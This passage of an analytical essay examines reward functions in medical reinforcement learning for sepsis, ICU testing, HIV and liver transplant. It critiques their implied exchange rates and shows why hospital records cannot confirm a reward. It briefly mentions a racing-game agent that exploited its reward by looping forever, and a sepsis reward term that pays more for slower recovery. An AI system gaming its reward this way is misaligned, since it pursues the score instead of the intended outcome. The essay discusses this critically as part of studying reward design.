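Lizotte and Laber describe the choice between such rules as subjective and prefer whichever acceptable rule leaves the doctor more options. That preference is reasonable for a tool that supports doctors who have other information about the patient. But the results also indicate that the outcomes do little to narrow the choice of drug when nobody weighs them against each other. In a randomized trial with careful measurements, the ordinary non-dominance rule kept an average of 4.14 of the five drugs, and it excluded none for about a third of patient states.

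### From a set of options to a single decision

Someone who wants one recommendation has to narrow the set. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) shows what this can involve. It uses the records of 6,060 MIMIC-III patients to learn when to order each of four blood tests. Each hour, the policy either orders a given test or doesn't.

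The reward has four components, and each has its own Q-value:

- **Patient state.** Ordering a test earns 1 if the patient's SOFA score, a measure of organ failure from 0 to 24 in which higher is worse, has risen by at least 2 since the previous hour.
- **Treatment.** Ordering a test earns credit if the patient receives a treatment such as antibiotics or dialysis in the next hour.
- **Information.** Ordering a test earns more the further its predicted result lies from the last measured one, once the difference passes a minimum.
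- **Cost.** Ordering a test loses e^(−Δ/6), where Δ is the number of hours since the last such test. Repeating a test after one hour costs 0.85, and repeating it after a day costs 0.02.

Cheng and colleagues never add the four together. The policy orders a test only if, for every component d,

Q_d(order) + ε_d > Q_d(do not order)

where ε_d is a tolerance. A positive tolerance lets the policy order a test that is somewhat worse on that component. The important one is the tolerance for cost, because ordering a test always costs something at the time, and a strict rule would presumably order very few.

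Cheng and colleagues chose this tolerance so that the policy would recommend about as many tests as doctors had ordered in the training data. This avoids asking anyone how to weigh a blood test against earlier treatment, but it bases that tradeoff on the doctors' own ordering rate, which is an odd choice in a study motivated by the concern that doctors order too many tests. They then added a rule that recommends a test at the end of any 24-hour period without one, to reflect hospital protocols.

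The paper reports that the final policy ordered 44% fewer white blood cell tests and 27% fewer lactate tests than doctors. These figures are surprising for a policy tuned to match the number of orders, and the counting method probably explains much of the gap. When the policy recommended a test several times in a row and the doctor ordered none in between, the paper counted only the first recommendation, because the later ones were made without the result that the first test would have given. That reason is fair, but the counting method makes the 44% a poor guide to how many tests the policy would save on a ward.

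The components can be wrong even when they are well balanced. In the published formula, the patient-state component gives credit for testing when the organ failure score has just risen. Riachi and colleagues read it as a penalty for rising organ failure and warn that it would discourage testing the sickest patients, but that objection doesn't apply to the published formula. The treatment component seems more doubtful to me. If a doctor decides to start dialysis and orders a routine blood test while the machine is being set up, the formula credits the test for a decision it didn't influence.

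### Choosing what to weigh

Newer methods make it easier to change the weights, but someone must still choose the components. Bansal and Sharma trained models that take the weights as an input, so a doctor could in principle move from 70% survival and 30% length of stay to equal weights without retraining. They conclude that the best of these models adapts well. Their evidence is weak, because on one of the two measures, two of the fixed policies used for comparison got exactly the same score at all eleven weightings. That could happen only if each policy's survival score and length-of-stay score were identical. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to handle weightings it did not see in training, as well as new tasks after a few examples. So far, it has been tested only on simulated control problems, not on patients.

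The choice of outcomes in the reward can matter as much as their weights. When Lizotte and colleagues analyzed the schizophrenia trial using only symptoms and body mass, perphenazine and quetiapine were inferior for every patient at every weighting. When they added quality of life, this was no longer true of either drug. A hospital that used the two-outcome analysis to decide which drugs to stock might have dropped both. The researchers could add quality of life only because the trial staff had measured it.

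Hospital records often don't allow this. Suppose that treatments A and B lead to equally long stays, and that researchers weigh survival against length of stay because those are the outcomes in the database. A has the higher survival rate, so it scores higher at every weighting that gives survival any weight. The analysis would discard B as dominated, even though B is better for everyone who sets u below 0.64.

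## The rewards researchers have written in and what they lead to

Most researchers choose the outcomes and weights themselves and write the reward as a formula. In sepsis, they have based rewards on survival, the stage of the illness, falls in the predicted risk of death, and improvements in organ function and blood tests. A formula with more than one term also sets exchange rates, such as how large a change in a blood test counts as much as a death. Papers seldom state these rates, and some are hard to defend. The rates and worked examples below are calculated from the published formulas, not quoted from the papers.

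### Survival alone

Komorowski and colleagues used the simplest reward. As Riachi and colleagues describe it, a stay earns +100 if the patient is alive ninety days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty for a death eighteen steps (three days) from now still counts as −83, so a late death is penalized almost as heavily as an early one.

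The drawback of a survival reward is that it gives the algorithm very little feedback. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) used sepsis records in which the average stay had 13 steps. A survival reward is zero at every step but the last. If the patient dies, the reward doesn't show which of the 13 treatments contributed, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Riachi and colleagues add that such sparse rewards make an algorithm need more data and make off-policy estimates noisier. Most of the more complicated rewards are attempts to give the algorithm some feedback at every step.

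### Values from physicians

One way to do this is to ask physicians what each stage of the illness is worth. Tsoukalas, Albertson and Tagkopoulos (2015), in *From Data to Optimal Decision Making*, did so for a policy that chooses antibiotics, using the records of 1,492 patients. They sorted patients by infection, blood pressure and SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), which means a combination of signs such as fever and a fast heart rate. The physicians supplied these values:

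| State | What it means | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | | 100,000 |
| No SIRS | | 50,000 |
| Probable SIRS | No infection, too few measurements to check for SIRS | 5,000 |
| SIRS | Signs of inflammation | −50 |
| Bacteremia | Bacteria in the blood, no SIRS | −10,000 |
| Bacteremia, probable sepsis | Infection, too few measurements to check for SIRS | −12,500 |
| Probable septic shock | Infection and low blood pressure, too few measurements to check for SIRS | −15,000 |
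| Sepsis | SIRS and infection | −40,000 |
| Septic shock | Sepsis and low blood pressure | −60,000 |
| Death | | −100,000 |

The three "probable" states exist because the database lacked some measurements. A patient with an infection and low blood pressure scores −60,000 if the chart has enough measurements to confirm SIRS, and −15,000 if it doesn't. The 45,000 difference is nearly half the penalty for death, and a nurse can produce it by not charting a temperature. Some allowance for doubt is reasonable, since a few of the unconfirmed patients may not have septic shock, but this one is too large. Missing measurements are also common in the data, where "probable SIRS" accounts for 46% of the transitions.

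The values also add up over time. If the value of the current state counts at every step and the penalty for death counts only once, two steps in septic shock carry a larger total penalty than death (120,000 against 100,000, before discounting). Physicians who rank ten states from best to worst may not have considered these totals.

One advantage of the table is that a doctor can read it and object to a particular number. Tsoukalas and colleagues built their software so that users can change the values and recompute the policy.

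### Falls in the predicted risk of death

Another approach is to predict each patient's risk of death at every step and reward a fall in it. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, took such a reward from earlier work by Peng and colleagues. They trained a neural network to predict the probability f of death within thirty days, and then set

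r = log [ f / (1 − f) ] − log [ f′ / (1 − f′) ]

where f is the prediction now and f′ the prediction one step later. The quantity f / (1 − f) is the odds of death, so the reward is the fall in the log-odds. It gives feedback at every step and still concerns survival.

Measuring the reward in log-odds magnifies changes in small risks. A fall in the risk of death from 2% to 1% earns 0.70, and so does a fall from 50% to 33%. The reward therefore treats saving one in a hundred low-risk patients as equal to saving seventeen in a hundred high-risk patients. A reward based on the change in probability wouldn't do this.

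Riachi and colleagues raise a different objection. The network learned its predictions from patients whom doctors treated in the usual way. If a new policy treats patients differently, the same blood pressure and lactate may go with a different risk of death, and the reward would then be wrong for the policy trained on it.

Parbhoo and colleagues also used the log-odds of death, on the advice of clinicians they worked with, but they penalized the policy for the level at each step instead of the change. A patient with a steady 20% risk has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting that negative number adds 1.39 to the total reward at every step, so a long uneventful stay scores better than a short one. Rewarding the change would give this patient zero throughout. Parbhoo and colleagues planned over a fixed twenty hours, which limits the effect. They also note that relatively little clinical literature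 addresses what to optimize in sepsis, which helps explain why researchers have come up with so many different rewards.

### Organ failure and lactate

The formula that later sepsis studies have borrowed most visibly comes from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. It uses the SOFA score and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. For every step but the last,

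r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The square bracket is 1 if the condition in it holds and 0 otherwise. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. It leaves small changes almost as they are (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997) and compresses large ones (tanh 1 is 0.76 and tanh 4 is 0.999). At the end of the stay, the reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies.

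Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the same ingredients with different weights:

r = −0.1 × SOFA − 1 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

with +25 for survival and −25 for death. In the published version, the lactate term subtracts the later lactate from itself, which would always give zero. This is presumably a misprint for the change in lactate.

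A lactate rise of 1 costs 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 in both formulas. Dividing by the price of one SOFA point gives the exchange rate between the two:

| | Raghu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a one-point rise in SOFA | 0.125 | 1 |
| Cost of a lactate rise of 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Difference between survival and death | 30 | 50 |
| SOFA points that cost as much as a lactate rise of 1 | 12.2 | 1.5 |
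| SOFA points that cost as much as one extra percentage point of death risk | 2.4 | 0.5 |

With the 2017 weights, a lactate rise of 1 lowers the reward as much as a worsening of about 12 SOFA points, which is half the scale. Even a rise of 0.1, the smallest that shows when lactate is reported to one decimal place, lowers it more than a whole SOFA point does. The 2022 weights make SOFA eight times as important relative to lactate, not counting the further penalty of 0.1 per step for as long as the higher score lasts. These ratios differ so much that a doctor could hardly defend both, though one might be defensible.

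Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of weights and wanted the rewards during the stay to be small enough not to outweigh the reward for survival. They used tanh because the largest lactate changes were much bigger than the average one. These are sensible considerations for training a network, but they don't help determine how many SOFA points a rise in lactate is worth.

HIV treatment offers another example. Parbhoo and colleagues scored each visit as

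r = −0.7 log(viral load) + 0.6 log(CD4 count) − 0.2 × (number of mutations)

where CD4 cells are the immune cells that the virus destroys, and mutations matter because they can make the virus resistant to drugs. If the virus is undetectable, a bonus of 5 replaces the viral load term. They gave viral load the largest weight because it often gives the earliest sign that treatment is failing, which is at least a medical reason. Assuming logarithms to base ten, one more mutation costs about as much as a doubling of the viral load, and the bonus is worth as much as a 14-million-fold fall in a detectable virus. A large bonus makes sense when the aim is to keep the virus undetectable. Whether 5 is the right size is harder to say, and Parbhoo and colleagues also tested other weights for viral load and CD4 count.

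### A score that counts the treatment

Using SOFA in a reward for vasopressor dosing causes a further problem, because the score depends on the dose. In the original 1996 definition, a mean blood pressure under 70 without vasopressors scores 1 point. A patient on noradrenaline, the usual first vasopressor, scores 3 points at up to 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute and 4 above that, regardless of blood pressure. The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, changes the dose limits but still gives more points for higher doses.

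Counting the noradrenaline dose in the SOFA score is reasonable for describing how sick a patient is, since a patient who needs a lot of the drug to maintain blood pressure is in worse shape than one who needs none. But a treatment policy chooses the dose, so its own action changes the score. Starting noradrenaline in a patient with low blood pressure adds 2 SOFA points at once, even if the drug fully restores blood pressure.

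The invented patient from the opening section shows the effect. The doctor gave only fluid in the first step and added a vasopressor at 0.10 in the second, while lactate fell from 4.1 to 3.6 and then to 2.3. Suppose that the vasopressor was noradrenaline, that the patient's SOFA score was 8 at the start, and that only the blood pressure part of the score changed. The empty reward column can now have three different sets of entries:

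| Window | Survival only (Komorowski and colleagues) | 2017 weights (Raghu and colleagues) | 2022 weights (Wang and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours 0–4 | 0 | +0.90 | +0.12 |
| Hours 4–8 | 0 | +1.47 | −1.08 |
| Last window | +100 | +15 | +25 |

Every measurement in the patient's chart improved between hours 4 and 8. The 2017 weights give this step the higher reward of the two, but the 2022 weights give it a negative reward, mainly because the patient is now on noradrenaline.

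A policy trained with the 2022 weights may still recommend vasopressors. In Wang and colleagues' results, the policy recommended them for 14.1% of patients in the first two hours after the onset of sepsis and 13.7% in the next two, while doctors gave them to 10.7% and 11.8%. The later benefits in lactate and survival may have outweighed the immediate penalty. The penalty is still a mistake, because it undervalues vasopressors by an amount that nobody chose.

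### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add feedback at every step without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell worked it out in 1999, and Riachi and colleagues recommend it for medical rewards. Choose any function Φ(s) of the patient's state, called the potential, and add to each step's reward

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. This is potential-based shaping. The potential could be an estimate of the chance of survival, for example, so that the policy gets credit as soon as the patient's outlook improves.

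It works because the additions cancel. Over a stay with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which becomes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and the −γΦ(s₁) cancels the +γΦ(s₁) from the first step. Each later step cancels part of the one before it in the same way. If the potential is zero once the stay has ended, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the patient's condition at the start. Every policy gets the same addition, so their ranking can't change. Riachi and colleagues note that without further knowledge of the transition probabilities, no other form of addition guarantees this.

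They also point out that neither the SOFA and lactate reward nor the death-risk reward has this form, though some of the terms come close. The term for the change in SOFA would fit with a potential of −0.125 × SOFA if there were no discounting and the potential returned to zero at the end. The fall in log-odds nearly fits too, but its potential isn't reset to zero when the stay ends, so without discounting it adds up to the log-odds of death at the start minus the log-odds at the end. A policy trained on it minimizes the network's last predicted risk of death, which isn't the same as maximizing survival.

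The lactate term fails for a different reason. It applies tanh to the change in lactate, not to its level. Suppose lactate rises by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, ending where it began. The rise subtracts 2 × tanh(4) = 2.0 from the reward, and the four falls add 4 × 2 × tanh(1) = 6.1. The net gain is about 4.1 before discounting, more than a quarter of the reward for survival.

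In the racing game, a program found a loop of this kind and drove round it forever. A sepsis policy is unlikely to do the same, because fluids and vasopressors give only loose control over lactate. A more realistic concern is that the term can reward a slow recovery more than a fast one. If treatment brings lactate down from 5 to 1 within four hours, the term adds 2.0. If lactate falls by 1 in each four-hour step, the same recovery takes sixteen hours and the term adds 6.1, about three times as much. This is surely the reverse of what Raghu and colleagues intended. They could have avoided it by capping the lactate level first and then taking the difference.

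A correct shaping term does not change which policy is best under the original reward. If that reward counts survival and ignores disability, the best policy under the shaped reward is still chosen without regard to disability.

### Rewards in recent work

Some researchers now learn a reward from clinical notes, but hand-written formulas remain in use. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) trained a model to simulate how patients' conditions change and used the simulated patients to train a policy. For sepsis, they reused the three terms from 2017 with weights that clinicians set. For mechanical ventilation, they wrote a new reward based on target ranges. An oxygen saturation from 94% to 98% adds a fixed amount to the reward, and a value outside that range subtracts half that amount. The same rule applies to mean blood pressure, with a target range of 70 to 80.

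Doctors can easily check target ranges, but the reward is flat outside them. An oxygen saturation of 99% is penalized as much as one of 70%, which is an emergency. The rewards also add up over time, so keeping a patient on the ventilator for another day with both measurements in range gives a higher total than taking the patient off it, unless discounting the delayed survival reward subtracts more than the extra day adds. Yu and colleagues' earlier ventilation reward, which has seven weights, includes a penalty for each hour on the ventilator.

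*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of simulated patients on which researchers can compare algorithms. Its sepsis reward combines a smoothed version of SOFA with a penalty for using vasopressors. *MedGym* leaves lactate out of the reward and tracks it separately as a measure of safety. A deliberate penalty for vasopressors is easier to defend than one that comes in through SOFA, because the drugs have side effects and other researchers can change the penalty. An algorithm's success on the simulated sepsis patients depends on this penalty, so researchers who disagree with it will need to change it.

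The most fully documented recent example concerns liver transplants. Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, used records of 43,595 people on the United States waiting list. Each time a patient has a new MELD score, a measure of liver disease in which higher is worse, the policy can accept a donor liver, keep the patient waiting, or take the patient off the list. The final outcomes have these rewards:

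- a successful transplant, +1
- recovery without a transplant, +1
- death on the waiting list, or removal as too sick, −1
- failure of the new liver, or death, within a year of the transplant, −4

Keeping the patient waiting earns

(old MELD − new MELD) × min(new MELD, 24) / 24

plus 1 if the liver on offer later failed in the person who received it, or 0.25 if nobody used it.

Melehy and colleagues argue that a failed transplant deserves a heavy penalty because it loses at least two lives, since someone else could have had the liver. That argument suggests a penalty of −2 if a death on the waiting list is −1. They tried −2, −4 and −8, and chose −4 and the other weights by looking for a policy that avoided many of the failed transplants, kept most of the successful ones, and made few transplants overall.

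The penalty for a failed transplant decides whether some patients get a liver. If a patient will certainly die without this liver and the transplant has a probability p of failing, then, ignoring discounting, the transplant is worth (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p, and refusing it is worth −1. The policy should accept the liver only if p is below 40%. With a penalty of −2, the limit would be 67%, and with −8 it would be 22%. A patient facing a 50% chance of failure would get the liver under one of the three penalties and die on the waiting list under the other two. Surgeons do have to make such decisions, and they may well be right to save a scarce organ for someone with better prospects, but that is a judgement about fairness between patients. The selection measures also already favoured caution, because they ranked fewer transplants as better.

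The rewards for waiting are stranger. In the published formula, a rise in MELD from 24 to 34 lowers the reward by 10, ten times as much as a death on the list. Turning down a liver that later failed gets the same reward as a successful transplant, and a patient can receive this reward several times. The resulting policy avoided 73% of the transplants that had failed, kept 93% of those that had succeeded, and found a possible donor for 47% of the patients who had died or become too sick while waiting. Melehy and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and say the model isn't ready for use.

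### Low doses for the sickest patients

Most of the evidence suggests that different reasonable rewards can lead to meaningfully different treatment, so odd exchange rates probably matter. However, it is often hard to separate the effect of the reward from other causes.

The best-known case is the sepsis policy that Raghu and colleagues trained on 17,898 patients. It resembled the doctors' treatment in important ways, including sparing use of vasopressors, for patients with low and medium SOFA scores, but not for those with scores above 15. Riachi and colleagues report that it recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients, who usually get the most. Raghu and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the small number of such patients and advised against relying on the policy for them.

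Gottesman and colleagues gave a fuller explanation in 2018, which Riachi and colleagues describe. Doctors treat severe sepsis aggressively, so high doses appear in the records alongside high SOFA scores, which the reward penalizes. The records include hardly any very sick patients who got little treatment, so the algorithm can't learn that undertreating them would be worse.

The point about missing comparisons is convincing, but the published formula penalizes high scores very little. A patient whose SOFA score stays at 20 loses 0.025 per step, the same as one whose score stays at 2. Over the three days of data, this penalty totals at most 0.45, compared with 15 for a death. The high doses probably looked bad mainly because many of the patients who got them died.

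Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with the death-risk reward, which has no SOFA term. Their policies rarely gave maximum doses to the sickest patients, although doctors commonly did, and were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores under 5. This suggests that the low doses have more to do with gaps in the records than with the SOFA penalty, and that a better formula alone would not have prevented them.

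### Changing the reward and keeping the rest

Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of the reward directly, by comparing the death-risk reward with several long-term ones. They used data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with one-hour steps and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The long-term rewards combined how long the patient survived with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, and a constant C set the balance. Only survival time matters when C is large, but a small C makes the final SOFA score matter a lot among patients who live for more than a year.

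Every long-term reward led to high doses of fluid more often than the short-term one did. With C at 100, the policy gave the highest fluid level 40% of the time. The policies also differed considerably between values of C. All of these rewards are defensible descriptions of what a hospital wants for its patients, yet they lead to quite different amounts of fluid.

Part of the difference may be noise. Training starts from random settings, and Lu and colleagues trained each version five times. The policies varied much more between runs with the long-term rewards than with the short-term reward. They also had to select the best of the five runs differently, because the estimator they used for the short-term reward was not feasible for the long-term ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the reward can change the treatment than that long-term rewards generally lead to more fluid.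 Choices other than the reward also had large effects. When Lu and colleagues left past treatments out of the patient's state, the average vasopressor dose rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, asked whether a policy trained on one reward still scores well on another. They used 1,118 intensive care admissions of Dutch patients with COVID-19. The policy sets the ventilator's oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The reward during the stay depends on how well the lungs take up oxygen and remove carbon dioxide. The reward at the end depends on survival, length of stay and where the patient goes after leaving hospital. They used length of stay as a stand-in for quality of life because the records held too little information from after discharge.

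Roggeveen and colleagues didn't know how to balance the two parts of the reward, so they used six weightings, from 0.25 to 8. They trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each, one that always picks the highest Q-value and one that may move each control only one level at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in a first evaluation. When the researchers scored each of these under the five weightings it had not been trained on, 44% no longer did well.

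The policies had not changed, so the new weightings caused all the failures. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that the failing policies may have overfitted or generalize poorly, and they propose keeping only those that do well throughout. This filter is useful for a hospital that can't decide on a weighting. But some of the rejected policies may have been right for patients who care much more about survival than about a short stay, in which case their low scores under other weightings are not a flaw. The filter also can't detect an outcome missing from all six rewards. One model that passed both rounds had an unexplained bias against one combination of pressure and oxygen, which the researchers found only by inspecting the model.

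### Good policies from wrong rewards

Some experiments suggest that the reward matters much less than this. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained offline algorithms with deliberately wrong rewards on standard test problems, such as making a simulated robot walk. Some of the rewards were zero everywhere, and others were the true reward with its sign reversed. On many of the datasets, the policies still performed well when judged by the true reward.

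Their explanation is that cautious offline algorithms, such as the conservative Q-learning that Melehy and colleagues used for liver transplants, give low values to actions that are rare in the data. The resulting policy tends to stay in situations the data cover. If the data come mostly from good behaviour, staying within them is enough to produce good behaviour. For example, a recording of a walking robot typically ends when the robot falls, so long recordings mostly show good walking, and a policy has to keep the robot from falling to stay within the data.

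This is somewhat reassuring for medicine, because doctors' decisions are mostly sensible, so a cautious algorithm with a poor reward may do little worse than the doctors. According to Riachi and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues later kept a similar reward but limited how far the policy could depart from the doctors' treatment. However, the result for robots may not carry over fully. A long walk is a sign that a robot has good balance, but a long stay in intensive care is not a sign of good treatment, since patients who leave early may have either recovered or died.

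A good result also doesn't show that the reward was right. If a reward and its opposite lead to the same policy, that policy's success can't be evidence for either. Li and colleagues knew their policies were good only because the simulator also computed the true reward, and a hospital has no equivalent. A policy that hardly depends on its reward also mostly copies the doctors, so it can't improve much on their treatment.

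Policies with similar scores can also differ in how they treat patients. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) trained sepsis policies on a mixture of an ordinary reward and the result of a debate. In the debate, two programs take turns citing measurements from the patient's chart to support different treatments, and a model of a human judge picks the better-supported one. The judge strongly favoured the resulting policies over one trained on the ordinary reward alone, but the estimated survival scores of all the policies, with +1 for discharge and −1 for death, were almost the same.

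Lu and colleagues saw something similar without changing the reward. When they retrained the same model from different random settings, the policies' estimated values were close, but their vasopressor doses were not.

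## Why the records cannot show that an assumed reward is right

Researchers usually defend a reward by reporting that the policy it produced scores higher than doctors, that it often agrees with them, or that fewer patients died when doctors happened to follow it. These checks can expose a bad policy, but they can't confirm the reward, because the records would be equally probable under any reward.

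### The probability of the records

For one patient, the probability of the recorded stay is

P(s₀) × π_b(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_b(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The probability of one patient's record is the product of the chance that the patient arrives in state s₀, the chance π_b(a | s) that doctors choose each recorded treatment a in state s, and the chance P(s′ | s, a) that the patient then moves to state s′. Multiplying these products over all patients gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of records.

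Statisticians use the likelihood to compare hypotheses. If the records are ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under another, they support the first by a factor of ten. But the reward R doesn't appear in the likelihood. A researcher who sets the worth of survival with a disability, u, at 0.5 and one who sets it at 0.8 assign the same probability to every stay, so the records don't support either value over the other, however many patients they cover.

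In the invented case from the opening section, 140 of 200 patients were stable after treatment a and 60 were in shock. These outcomes contribute 0.7¹⁴⁰ × 0.3⁶⁰ to the likelihood. Changing the penalty for side effects from −5 to −50 lowers the Q-value from 56.4 to 11.4 but does not change that contribution.

Recorded deaths and disabilities can't show that an assumed reward is right either, because they enter the product of probabilities only as patient states. If the records came from a game, the score at each move would add a third kind of factor, the probability of the score given the state and action. A wrong guess about the scoring would soon conflict with the recorded scores. Hospital records include no such scores to check an assumed reward against.

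Doctors' values surely influence their choices, and the argument no longer holds if a researcher adds an assumption about how. For example, a researcher could assume that doctors always choose the treatment with the highest Q-value under their own reward. If they chose B over A in the earlier example, their u would then have to be below about 0.64. The likelihood would depend on the reward, because π_b would. But the result would depend on the assumption being correct, and it would describe what doctors value, which may differ from what patients value.

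### How the reward enters off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation may seem to avoid the problem, since it scores a policy using what happened to real patients. The most common form is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate as

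V = (1/N) Σ wₙ Gₙ

where N is the number of patients and Gₙ is patient n's return, the sum of rewards over the stay. The weight wₙ is the product, over every step of the stay, of

π_e(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π_e is the policy under evaluation. Suppose that a patient's doctors made three decisions, that they would make them in such patients with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and that the new policy always recommends all three. The weight is 1 / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25) = 20, so this patient stands in for 20. If the policy would never have made one of the three decisions, the weight is zero and the patient drops out.

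Long stays make this very unreliable. If doctors choose the policy's treatment half the time at each step, only one 13-step stay in 8,192 matches throughout, and that patient gets a weight of 8,192. Gottesman and colleagues tested several estimators on sepsis records, with +100 for survival and −100 for death. The unweighted ones gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which makes the estimates less erratic but introduces some bias.

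Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the actual treatment at every step for only 167 patients.

More patients would reduce the variance, but someone would still have to supply the reward. Take 2,000 invented patients with the outcomes of treatments A and B from the earlier example, half of them on each treatment by chance. To evaluate the policy "always A", each patient on A gets a weight of 2 and each patient on B gets 0. Of the 1,000 patients on A, 560 recovered fully and 240 survived with a disability, so the estimate is

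(1/2,000) × 2 × (560 + 240u) = 0.56 + 0.24u

The same calculation for B gives 0.666 + 0.074u. Entering two values of u gives opposite rankings:

| Policy | u = 0.5 | u = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 0.680 | 0.752 |
| Always B | 0.703 | 0.725 |

The patients, outcomes and weights are the same in both columns.

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) write the value of a policy as w · μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature in the reward, such as hours on a ventilator, and w lists the features' weights. Researchers can estimate μ from the records but have to choose w. More elaborate methods still require them to choose a reward. For example, the doubly robust estimator, which Riachi and colleagues describe, combines importance sampling with a model of how patients respond, and its formula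 still includes the reward.

### A higher score than the doctors

Komorowski and colleagues reported that the treatments their sepsis policy selected had, on average, a reliably higher value than those human doctors chose. If the estimate is accurate, the policy is better by the researchers' reward. But an algorithm that searches for the highest total under some reward should usually beat doctors who weren't trying to maximize that reward, whether or not the reward is a good one.

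Some comparisons can never favour the doctors. Roggeveen and colleagues calculate "delta-Q", the Q-value of the policy's action minus that of the doctor's, and suggest that a positive result may point to better treatment. But delta-Q can never be negative for a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value. Doctors can still use delta-Q to see where a model disagrees with them most, which is one of the uses Roggeveen and colleagues propose.

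The estimates can also be badly wrong. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in Komorowski and colleagues' own results, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 repetitions. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same thing with one of their estimators. The estimate for a no-treatment policy gives weight only to patients whose doctors gave neither treatment, and those patients were less sick to begin with.

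Komorowski and colleagues gave this explanation in their reply, but argued that their own policy didn't benefit in the same way, because on average it gave higher doses of vasopressors than doctors did and so couldn't have been selecting untreated patients. This is a fair defence against that charge, but a policy can give plenty of drugs and still match mainly short, uncomplicated stays, as in Gottesman and colleagues' test. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* gives another reason for doubt.

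*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) grouped patients by their similarity to typical cases. For two of the groups, the sepsis policy recommended moderate fluids with a low dose of vasopressor. Doctors in the data never gave that combination to such patients, so reweighting the records cannot show how the patients would have fared on it.

Estimates from a model of the patients vary less but can be far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so a survivor with a 13-step stay scores about 51. Their model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require the policy to prevent every death and cut the average stay to about seven steps.

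### Agreement with the doctors

Researchers also report how often a policy matches doctors' decisions, as Yu and colleagues did for ventilation and sedation. Close agreement gives some reassurance that a policy won't do anything bizarre. It also makes off-policy evaluation more reliable, because more patients keep a nonzero weight in the estimate. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that medical records are best suited to refining existing practice.

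Agreement between the learned policy and the doctors is weak evidence that the reward is right. Any policy is the best one under some reward, so a researcher could match the doctors' most common treatment in every state with a reward that doesn't refer to the patient's health at all. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, because the policy's treatment may be better than the doctors' or may be a mistake.

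Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of their 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended treatment. They offered this as evidence that the policy avoids treatments doctors almost never give. But a treatment that doctors choose in 6% of their decisions in a state is still a large departure from usual care, and they may have had good reasons for choosing differently in the other 94%.

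### Lower death rates where doctors followed the policy

A more persuasive check compares patients whose treatment was close to the policy's recommendation with the other patients. Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the policy's. A graph of mortality against the difference between the two doses is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a difference of zero.

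Gottesman and colleagues drew this graph for their learned policy and got the expected U shape. They also got a U shape for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

The main cause is confounding by severity, which means that how sick a patient is affects both the treatment and the chance of dying. Suppose that a drug has no effect whatever and that a policy recommends a low dose for everyone:

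| Patients | Doctor gave low dose (agrees) | Doctor gave high dose (disagrees) | Mortality at either dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 mildly ill | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| 200 severely ill | 20 | 180 | 50% |

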